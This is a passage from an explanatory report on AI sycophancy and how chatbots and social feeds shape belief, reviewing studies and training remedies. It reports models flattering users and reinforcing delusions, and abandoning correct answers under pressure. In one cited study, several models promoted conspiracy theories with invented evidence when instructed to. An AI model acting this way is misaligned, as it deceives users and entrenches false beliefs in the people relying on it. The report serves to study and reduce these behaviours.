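Zhou and Hou's method can detect such a decline but not establish its cause. Three months is a short basis for a projection, and a spring with less news could also have reduced the number of notes. Indicator reported signs of fatigue among contributors in late 2025, when about 90% of notes were never published, which is discouraging for their writers. X could find out whether Grok is responsible by withholding it from a random group of users and counting the notes they write, rate and request.

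A small loss of volunteers could matter a great deal, because 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). AI is now replacing some of this work within Community Notes itself. X began letting automated accounts propose notes in September 2025, and by January 2026 they were writing about 18% of helpful notes, by Indicator's count. Human raters still decide which notes X displays, but *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers have made the program faster and increased the number displayed.

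In the model of weekly rounds, all this affects r, the rate at which the outside world corrects a mistake. Grok raises r when it gives someone a quick and accurate answer. It lowers r if an answer that X displays 44 times replaces a note that a volunteer would have written and thousands of people would have seen. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21 to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading, so some corrections would be lost even if the answers reached as many people as the notes.

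### AI writing tools in small discussion groups

*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on what happens when a platform gives its users AI writing tools. The researchers built a discussion site and recruited 680 Americans to use it in groups of five. Each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one of four tools.

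| Tool | What it did | Effect on participation | Effect on perceived quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Answered any question privately | Longer comments, and more willingness to join discussions | Comments seemed worse, and people rated the replies they got lower |
| Suggestions | Offered agreeing, neutral and disagreeing replies | Longer comments, and more willingness to join discussions | No clear change in comments, and slightly higher ratings for replies (weak evidence) |
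| Feedback | Commented on drafts | Longer comments | Lower ratings for replies |
| Conversation starters | Proposed ways to begin | Longer comments, and more equal participation | Comments seemed worse, and lower ratings for replies |

People with the chat tool averaged 29 words per comment, compared with 19 in the groups without AI. All four tools led to more "dislike" reactions. Møller and colleagues conclude that the tools can lower the quality of a conversation even for people who don't use them.

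The suggestions tool offered users agreeing, neutral and disagreeing replies. They chose an agreeing reply 48.6% of the time and a disagreeing one 21.4% of the time. They chose agreement more often when discussing basic income (51.3%) than when discussing pets (43.3%). Since all three kinds were available, the preference for agreement came from the users, who may have wanted to get along with strangers. Something similar could have happened on Reddit. If people prefer to post the agreeable things an assistant writes, AI-assisted replies will tend to agree with the posts they answer even if the assistant isn't sycophantic.

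Nearly everyone given the chat tool used it, and about a quarter of their questions were requests to check facts, but only 13 to 16% of comments shared wording with the AI's answers. Counting only AI-written text would therefore miss most of the tool's influence. Participants were also more suspicious in the groups with AI, where they thought about 40% of the other members were using it, compared with 14% in the groups without it. This suspicion could help Ruth's readers discount a post that sounds like an assistant, but it could also make them discount a careful post that a person wrote alone.

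The experiment tested writing tools, not ranking, and each group talked for only half an hour. It shows that an assistant can change what people contribute to a discussion and how others receive those contributions. A ranking system that counts longer comments and more dislikes as engagement might spread such discussions further, but one that counts dislikes against them might show them to fewer people.

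### The spiral communities

Some people who have had intense conversations with chatbots meet online to share what they learned. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, describe "spiral" or "spiralist" communities, whose members write about digital awakening and the emergence of conscious AI. They share a vocabulary of recursion, mirrors and thresholds, with the spiral as their main symbol, and they increasingly validate one another's posts. Pollak and colleagues see this as a psychological, sociological and religious phenomenon, not an illness, and they note that people have always looked for meaning in uncertain times.

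They propose how a private conversation could become a shared belief. A user and a chatbot develop a set of ideas together, and the user, who often feels compelled to write, posts a lot of text about them. Others who have had similar conversations recognize the ideas and upvote the most striking versions. A community forms around those versions, and its posts may end up in the training data of later models. This is close to the loop in Ruth's case, except that the belief is about the nature of reality rather than migraines.

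Some members say April 2025 was their turning point. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update that month, and Pollak and colleagues suggest the update could serve as a natural experiment. But ChatGPT also gained memory across conversations that month, so the effects of the two changes would be difficult to separate. The sycophantic version was also in use for only a few days. Pollak and colleagues say that no estimate is yet available of how many people were drawn in at that time, and members looking back may choose that month because they have since read about the update.

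Chatbots could have supplied the shared imagery to each user separately, so the imagery doesn't by itself show that ideas spread from person to person. Pollak and colleagues cite evidence that some models drift toward themes of awakening and cosmic significance when they talk to each other without a human. Many people who had never met could therefore get much the same ideas from their chatbots and then find one another through a search.

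To show that a feed played a part, researchers would need to know what members believed before they first saw a spiral post, and whether they saw it because of ranking or because they went looking for it. Dated chat logs matched to each person's feed history could answer both questions. Pollak and colleagues' paper is conceptual and has no such data. The communities are good evidence that people take ideas from chatbots to social platforms and find approval there, but the role of ranking is still speculative.

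Pollak and colleagues also mention a case in which false information spread from the internet to assistants. In 2024, academics invented an eye condition and posted two obviously bogus papers about it on a preprint server, a site for research that hasn't been peer reviewed. Those two papers were enough for chatbots to later describe the condition as real to people who asked for medical information, and no feed had to make the papers popular first.

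### Which paths have evidence

The evidence is now strongest for the path through posts. On X, people ask an assistant about posts, and its answers appear in the same thread. In Møller and colleagues' experiment, access to an assistant changed what people wrote and how others rated it. The Reddit data suggest that the same happens with political comments, though it is uncertain how large the polarizing effect is, or whether it exists at all. Survey experiments also show that an assistant's verdict on a post or headline can change what readers believe, for better or worse.

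These studies support only one step in the path through the user, from seeing a post to asking an assistant about it, because none of them followed people after the assistant answered. The invented eye condition shows that false documents can reach assistants, but not that popular posts by people like Ruth reach them through training. None of the studies tested data links such as Meta's, or whether advertising makes either system worse.

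The largest gap in the evidence is how feeds rank AI-assisted posts. Researchers have counted how often X displayed Grok's answers, but they haven't tested whether the ranking shows an AI-assisted post to more people than an otherwise similar post. A platform could test this with records it already has. Outsiders could post matched pairs of comments, one written with a sycophantic assistant and one without, and compare how many people see each.

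## When the assistant pulls against the feed

An assistant could also correct what people pick up from their feeds. John Burn-Murdoch, the data editor of the *Financial Times*, argued in March 2026 that social media amplifies the political fringes, while chatbots usually draw people back toward moderate and expert opinion. In several experiments, chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, which supports part of his argument. But in most of those experiments, researchers had told the chatbot to disagree.

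### Burn-Murdoch's argument

According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), Burn-Murdoch groups TikTok with the printing press because both let more people publish, and contrasts them with radio and television, which favored elites and experts. He thinks chatbots resemble radio and television. The writer Dan Williams had made a similar case earlier that month. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026) quotes Williams's claim that chatbots "shift influence back towards expert opinion".

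In an earlier column, Burn-Murdoch found that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. For the new one, he tested the leading chatbots using the same data, tens of thousands of answers from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. According to his results, quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, all the chatbots moved users away from the most extreme positions. Grok steered conversations toward the center-right, which moved most users to the right but moved conservative hardliners toward the center. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them toward the center-left, by similar amounts.

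These users weren't real people. James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, describes the method in a critical reply in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, told half of them what to believe based on the survey, and had them discuss politics with each chatbot. He then calculated where each user ended up:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's first opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's response

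Suppose opinions run from −100 on the far left to 100 on the far right, and a chatbot's responses sit at 20. The formula moves every user a fifth of the way toward the chatbot, so a user who starts at 80 moves to 68, and one who starts at 0 moves to 4. Burn-Murdoch reported this pattern for Grok. The formula produces moderation whenever the chatbot is less extreme than the user. His analysis is therefore evidence about how extreme chatbots' answers are, but he assumed how far people move.

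Rosen-Birch objects to Burn-Murdoch's assumption that everyone moves 20% of the way toward a chatbot's views. Burn-Murdoch based it on a study in *Science* of real people's conversations with chatbots, but those chatbots were told to persuade, and the study doesn't imply that everyone would move that far toward an ordinary chatbot's views. Rosen-Birch also doubts that a language model playing a person changes its mind as a person would.

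He also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which seems unfair. Burn-Murdoch says his results hold after accounting for it, even when the chatbot knows the user's politics. In his formula, sycophancy weakens moderation without reversing it. If the chatbot moved halfway toward a user at 80, it would respond at 50, and the user would still move to 74. Only a response beyond 80 would make the user more extreme.

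But the formula doesn't include confidence. A real user could stay at 80 and become surer of that position because the chatbot had found some merit in it, and the added confidence would increase distortion if the evidence didn't justify it. Moderate opinions also aren't always more accurate. And if people with extreme views post more than others, they would be over-represented in a newest-first feed too, so the earlier column isn't evidence that ranking polarizes anyone.

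Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) also summarizes Burn-Murdoch's commercial argument. Social media companies profit from attention and can blame users for what they post. AI companies' customers usually want facts, often for important business decisions, and the companies are held responsible for errors. The argument is most convincing for business customers. A firm that gets bad tax advice from an assistant will probably find out, but someone who asks about a quarrel may never learn that the advice was one-sided. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also preferred the flattering replies.

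### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Real people changed their minds in a series of experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand began publishing in 2024. Participants describe a conspiracy theory they believe and explain why they believe it. A language model condenses this into one statement, and participants rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discuss it with a chatbot that argues against it, and rate it again. In the 2024 study, belief fell by much more than it usually does after a correction, and the effect was still there two months later.

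Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, looked for the reason by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment, with 1,290 people, gave these results:

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told participants that the chatbot would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
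| Told the chatbot to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the chatbot to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told the chatbot to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning clearly differed from the original. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects.

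A second experiment, with 903 people, added a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the debunking conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. Among people who had leaned toward believing their theory, 23% leaned against it afterward, compared with 1.5% in the control group. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation.

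Evidence therefore seems to matter more than the chatbot's manner or the back-and-forth. Whether the evidence comes from a machine doesn't seem to matter much, since Esther Boissin and colleagues found similar effects in 2025 when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, facts also affected extremity more than validation did, but the sycophantic chatbot chose facts that favored the user's side, so a chatbot's ability to find relevant facts can increase distortion as well as reduce it.

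Agreement from other people didn't block the correction. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared their theory, belief still fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group. This is encouraging for people in echo chambers, although the survey question measured agreement among friends and family, not in feeds.

Conspiracy theories often spread within days of a shocking event, when a chatbot has little evidence to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and within 11 days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Debunking conversations lowered belief by about 7 points more than conversations on an unrelated topic, and about 6 points more than a fact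 sheet. Because almost nothing was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, the chatbot in that experiment relied less on facts and more on urging caution and asking people to reflect.

Evidence on whether the effect carries over to later events is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had taken part in the debunking conversation were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting a few weeks later.

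### The same method in reverse

A chatbot can also talk people into a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 people who were unsure about a theory and told a chatbot to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects. People rated the chatbot as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory.

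An instruction to use only accurate information greatly reduced the effect of promotion, which then raised belief by only 4.6 points. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The remaining effect of promotion fits the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot could mislead people by choosing which true facts to report.

The researchers then told four newer models to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but not all newer models do.

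In the same experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. Promotion had much less effect. With the three models that complied, the proportion who would share a supportive post rose by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

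If people behave this way on real platforms, an assistant that corrects its users would change what reaches the feed more than one that misleads them. But nobody in the experiment posted anything. People may also hesitate to share a conspiracy theory because it could make them look foolish, even if they have started to believe it. Ruth wouldn't have that worry about sharing a story of how she got rid of her migraines.

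### Chatbots that take a political side

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could reduce hostility between parties. Each of 1,983 Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue, described their position on it, and then discussed it with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured affective polarization as the difference in how warmly people felt toward the two parties, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average difference before the conversation was 47.5 points.

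Compared with a chatbot that played a member of the person's own party and agreed with them, one that played a member of the other party and agreed reduced the gap in warmth toward the two parties by 5.3 points, mainly because people felt warmer toward the other party. A chatbot that played a member of their own party and disagreed reduced the gap by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt cooler toward their own party. One that played a member of the other party and disagreed also seemed to reduce the gap, but this effect disappeared among participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

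People's own positions didn't become more or less extreme, and nearly all the effects had disappeared a month later. Participants were less satisfied with these conversations than with those in which an ally agreed with them. The largest reduction came from a chatbot that agreed with the user, so agreement doesn't necessarily deepen political divisions. However, most assistants don't claim to belong to a party.

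The experiments by He and colleagues with left- and right-leaning fact-checking chatbots, mentioned earlier, measured accuracy instead of polarization. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by 0.9 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by about 0.8. The chatbot's politics mattered mainly for true headlines favoring the other party, which people were slower to accept when the chatbot's views also seemed far from their own.

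When participants could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This did little harm because both chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. The researchers had told both to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and an assistant without that instruction might do worse.

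Wrong verdicts lowered trust in true headlines by about 1 point, roughly as much as correct verdicts raised it. A chatbot that gave a clear verdict every time would therefore have to judge more than roughly half of true headlines correctly to do more good than harm.

### What separates correction from validation

The chatbot's instructions have the clearest effect, and researchers have tested them most directly. The same model can raise or lower belief in the same kind of theory depending on its instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The effect was larger when the chatbot made a greater share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. An ordinary assistant may therefore be a weak corrective on average, even though it favors the user.

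The subject of the conversation probably matters too. An assistant can draw on a large public record about the moon landings, but it has only the user's account of a family quarrel. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that assistants overpraise some subjects much more than others. Yet Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks with a correct answer and matters of preference, or between moral and nonmoral tasks. Their participants made decisions under rules that the chatbot could know in full, so the results may not apply to someone's own quarrel or invention. None of these experiments directly compared a public question with a private one.

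An assistant can still correct a user who has declared a belief, since everyone in the conspiracy experiments had declared one. But declaring a belief does influence which arguments an ordinary assistant offers. Conlon and Schwardmann found this by comparing users who leaned in opposite directions, so their evidence doesn't show how much more balanced the answer to a neutral question would be. Burn-Murdoch included users who hadn't disclosed their politics, but those users were simulated.

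Long use could make correction less likely. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often become more sycophantic when they can draw on a user's earlier conversations. An assistant that people have used for weeks can still change their views. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants discussed social media with an assistant they already knew. When it was instructed to present social media favorably, their views became 0.17 standard deviations more favorable than those of people who got a balanced account, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. But none of these experiments tested whether an assistant that remembers months of a user's enthusiasm will still challenge that enthusiasm.

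Users must also be willing to listen. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot that opposed people's opinions changed them more than an agreeable one did, but people trusted it less. Those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expressed more agreement with the next person they talked to online. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that people with more extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees. That finding is exploratory, and the chatbots appealed to political values. In *Just the Facts*, where the chatbots mostly offered evidence, belief fell even among the people who had been most certain.

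### When the assistant slows the feed

An assistant can correct a post only if someone asks about it. In the last week of September 2026, only about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Participants in the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, had agreed to take part and had to discuss their theory to complete the study.

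But corrections might not need to happen often. Suppose Ruth is 75% sure that her supplement works when the evidence warrants 30%, and the feed and her usual conversations with the assistant increase this 45-point distortion by 2% a week. If one conversation lowered her confidence by 13 points, about the effect in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the distortion would fall to 32 points and take about 17 weeks to grow back. One such conversation every four months would be enough to stop it from growing over the long run. This assumes that each conversation works as well as the first, and that the assistant has evidence as strong as the evidence against a typical conspiracy theory.

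An assistant is most likely to counteract the feed when a user asks about a claim that others have already investigated and the assistant reports the evidence against it, even if the user hopes the claim is true. If Ruth asks whether the mineral prevents migraines, the assistant can look for clinical trials, whose results don't depend on her story or on what her feed shows her. If it finds no trials and summarizes posts by other people who took the mineral, it will repeat the feed's claims instead of checking them. If she asks what it thinks of her discovery, it may not look for trials.

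## Changes to the assistant

Companies can train an assistant to be less sycophantic and test for sycophancy before release. Users can also reduce it by changing what they ask. Several training methods have made models less likely to accept a user's mistake, but some have also made models less likely to accept good evidence of their own mistakes.

### Training

In the earlier example, preference training raised the share of replies that flattered Ruth from 50% to 88%. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) propose subtracting a penalty from the score of replies that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making agreement with false beliefs more common than it was in the original model. The flattering reply to Ruth had a scoring advantage of 0.2, which a penalty of 0.2 would cancel.

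She would still get flattery half the time, because the penalty only stops preference training from adding more. Before that stage, developers usually train a model on example conversations, which can also add sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often open models sided with users' opinions after each stage of training. In two model families, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the increase came before preference training, which added nothing for SmolLM3 and 7.2 percentage points for Tülu 3.

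*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models trained only on a large body of text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that even the earliest models often abandoned their answers, so the two studies disagree about where this behavior starts.

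Removing flattering examples from the preference data may not be enough. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model's rate of agreement more than doubled after preference training on data with no obvious sycophancy. The increase was larger when the model that wrote the preferred answers was more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected answers. A method for tracing behavior to particular training examples failed to filter out this effect.

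In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need raters. The model first answers a plain question. The researchers then add a sentence to the question in which the user favors a wrong answer, and train the model to reply as it did to the plain version.

| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Accuracy on plain questions |
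|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, after | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, after | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on an older model's answers instead | 81.4% | 66.4% |

The method reduced accuracy little or not at all as long as the model learned from its own answers, but Gemini became less accurate and more sycophantic when it learned from the answers of a weaker, older model. Irpan and colleagues didn't measure whether users found the retrained models less warm or less satisfying.

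The questions were multiple-choice, so it was easy to write a version without the user's opinion. For Ruth's business plan, the plain version might present the plan as somebody else's. If the model also overpraises strangers' plans, this training would preserve the excessive praise. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) raises a similar concern about the method in general.

Developers have also trained models on the subjects where sycophancy is worst. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 with data on relationship guidance, and its sycophancy rate in those conversations was half that of Opus 4.6. It also improved in other areas of personal guidance. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new data.

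### Telling a warranted change of mind from capitulation

A test that counts every changed answer as sycophancy would penalize an assistant for correcting its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measure both whether a model keeps a right answer when challenged and whether it corrects a wrong one when given evidence. In the first case, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In the second, the user supplies a note containing evidence for the right answer.

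The four small open models in the test gave up right answers in 17 to 74% of cases, depending on the model, and used the evidence to correct wrong answers in 54 to 64%. They corrected fewer answers when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. But the notes always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note as true would get a perfect score for using evidence. The test therefore doesn't show how Ruth's assistant would respond if she pasted in a post with a false claim and an official-looking source.

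*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even a challenge without evidence can prompt a model to correct its own mistake if the model has enough space to reason before answering. The paper recommends counting these corrections alongside the right answers that a model abandons.

Many of the questions people ask an assistant have no agreed answer. For these, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compare a model's estimates under three conditions. The model estimates how likely something is, such as whether an action is morally acceptable, when the prompt contains nobody's opinion, when it says that a named person believes it, and when the user says "I believe" it. An opinion can be evidence, so some change may be reasonable. The sycophantic part is the extra change that occurs because the opinion is the user's:

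user effect = log-odds when the user believes it − log-odds when someone else does

| Model | Effect of someone else's belief | Extra effect when the belief is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on its most consistent estimates | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, preference-trained for consistency | 0.29 | 0.41 |

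An effect of 1.16 would move an estimate from 50% to 76%, and one of 0.12 would move it to 53%. Without the middle condition, all of GPT-4o mini's response would have looked like sycophancy, although most of it also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's.

The last two rows give the results of retraining the smallest Llama model. Both methods greatly reduced the user effect. But after fine-tuning, the model gave much more weight to other people's opinions, so the total effect of a user's stated belief fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. A retrained assistant might defer less to Ruth but more to a stranger's post that she brings to it, which would strengthen the path from feed to assistant.

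Atwell and colleagues also check whether a model's estimates are consistent with one another. They ask the model for its initial estimate and for how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false, then use Bayes's rule to calculate what its final estimate should be. If these figures imply a 46% chance that Ruth's supplement works, but the model estimates 70% after she states her belief, its estimate is 24 points higher than its own figures support.

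A model can be consistent but inaccurate, since it can reason correctly from a bad starting estimate. The comparison with a third person also assumes that this person knows as much as the user does. If Ruth were a neurologist, her opinion would deserve more weight than a stranger's.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* measures how sycophantic a reply seems to people. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations with a chatbot and rated its behavior. The scale's final eight items fall into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Raters trusted excited chatbots more and obsequious ones less. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust.

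A company that relied on users' reactions might therefore remove the flattery users dislike but leave the agreement they don't notice. The scale can't detect misplaced agreement by itself either, because an assistant that supports a user who is right also scores higher on uncritical agreement. It works best alongside a test of whether the agreement was warranted.

### Long conversations and the product people use

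A model that passes a test with one or two messages may still give in to the user later in a conversation. Au Yeung and colleagues describe SYCON-Bench, a test in which the user keeps up the pressure over several turns, and models typically gave in within a handful. Another test, Psychosis-bench, simulates conversations like those in media reports of chatbot-related delusions. Every model tested reinforced delusions to some degree, and on average the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. Larger models did no better at avoiding reinforcement.

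Most researchers test models through a programming interface, which lets them run thousands of conversations automatically. Ordinary users see a product such as the ChatGPT website, which may add its own instructions and filters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the website and half through the programming interface. Another language model played a user with conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants copied each message across by hand for the website conversations. Two people then graded every reply for four harmful behaviors, including sycophancy, and four helpful ones, including pushback.

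On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the interface as on the website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. Testing only through the interface would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn on the website, and it was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is more useful if a user's beliefs are escalating.

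The researchers also compared their October 2025 interface results for GPT-5 with results on the same prompts from August. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. A test result may therefore be out of date within two months, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

Each combination of model and access route had only 14 conversations, and the human graders agreed only moderately about individual behaviors. The conversations used ChatGPT's temporary mode, so they don't show the effect of memory. Both models are now old, but the differences between the website and the interface are a reason to check how newer models behave in the product itself.

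### What users can change

A user can ask an assistant to be critical. One instruction in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reads in part, "Treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree." *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested a similar instruction. In several settings, it reduced how often models switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, by up to 6.5 percentage points. It also sometimes made them unsure of answers they had previously got right.

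Researchers have also tested chatbots with instructions to be critical on people. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, a chatbot instructed to question users' views made their attitudes slightly less extreme. But the researchers wrote those instructions, so the result doesn't show what happens when users ask for criticism themselves. Users might take criticism more seriously because they requested it, or they might stop requesting it after the first unwelcome reply.

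Leaving one's opinion out of the question may work better than asking the assistant to ignore it. Ruth could ask what trials have found about the mineral without mentioning her recovery. Presenting her belief as a friend's would be less reliable. In Atwell and colleagues' tests, that would have removed nearly all of the effect on the small Llama model but little of it on GPT-4o mini.

In simulations, users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to spiral into false certainty, which is one argument for notices. One argument for limiting memory is that models in tests often became more sycophantic when they could draw on earlier conversations. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions for developers, including whether they have run controlled experiments comparing single sessions with longer use of memory, and what they found.

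Breaks might help for a related reason. In the chat logs of people with delusions described earlier, the chatbot's consistency with its own previous messages did the most to sustain the delusions. If Ruth takes a walk and returns to the same conversation, those messages are still there, but a new conversation with memory turned off would start without them. This is inferred from the logs rather than from a trial of breaks.

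### Incentives and outside pressure

A company that makes its assistant less agreeable risks losing users to a competitor that doesn't. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three chatbots, nearly half preferred a neutral or challenging one, so there is also demand for less agreeable assistants.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for flattering people. When the company introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. Some of these users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth rather than its agreement, but the two are hard to separate. On the Social Sycophancy Scale, people rated chatbots as more empathetic when the chatbots were more sycophantic.

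In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one mode designed for users' long-term well-being. A company would measure whether users later regretted a decision or made progress toward their goals, instead of rewarding replies that users like immediately. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out a task, thinks it through with them or challenges them.

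The main difficulty is connecting a distant outcome to a particular reply. If Ruth's business fails in the winter, the company may never hear about it. Even if it does, it can't easily tell whether the cause was the assistant's praise in March, a bad supplier or something else. A thumbs-up refers to one reply, which makes it much easier to use in training. An optional mode would also miss people who, perhaps like Ruth, don't think they need it.

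Public officials can give companies a reason to act that doesn't depend on what users prefer. In December 2025, the US National Association of Attorneys General wrote to the legal representatives of leading AI companies. In the letter, which Au Yeung and colleagues quote, the association called "sycophantic and delusional" AI a danger to the public, including children, and insisted that developers do more to prevent harmful outputs and add safeguards. State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection laws, though the letter isn't a law.

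The audit by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that any testing requirement would be more effective if officials made companies test the product people use, in long conversations, and repeat the tests after each update. Companies should also announce updates, because outside researchers otherwise can't tell which version they have tested. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend testing before release and monitoring afterward, much as regulators track the side effects of medicines.

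### The risk of overcorrection

Training an assistant to resist pressure from users can also make it less responsive to evidence. Ma and colleagues trained four models to keep right answers under pressure, using four sets of questions for each model. The models then gave up right answers less often in 12 of the 16 cases, but in nine of those 12 they also became worse at using evidence presented in at least one of two ways. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 gave up right answers 33 percentage points less often, but corrected wrong ones 49 to 54 points less often when the user supplied evidence.

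Whether that is an improvement depends on how often users are right. Suppose every challenge is either an unsupported objection to a right answer or good evidence against a wrong one, and that wrongly giving in is as harmful as wrongly holding firm. With these figures, the training would do more harm than good if users were right in more than about 40% of challenges. That might well be true for an assistant that mainly talks to doctors about medicine.

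The trade-off can be avoided. Training Llama 3.1 on both skills together, using the same questions, reduced capitulation by 26 points and slightly improved its use of evidence. However, joint training failed to improve both skills in seven of the 16 cases. All four models were small, and larger ones may be better at telling evidence from pressure.

The mix of correct and mistaken users in the training examples probably matters. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes a model that was trained only on examples where users answered math problems correctly, and that learned to confirm incorrect answers too. A model trained only on mistaken users could similarly learn to disagree with everyone. To avoid this, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses each trivia question twice, rewarding the model for agreeing when the user is right and for correcting the user when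 the user is wrong.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* that simpler remedies often lead models to reject users' correct statements. They instead reward each step of a model's reasoning according to how much it reduces uncertainty about the right answer. Training this way requires a known right answer, and Ruth's business plan doesn't have one.

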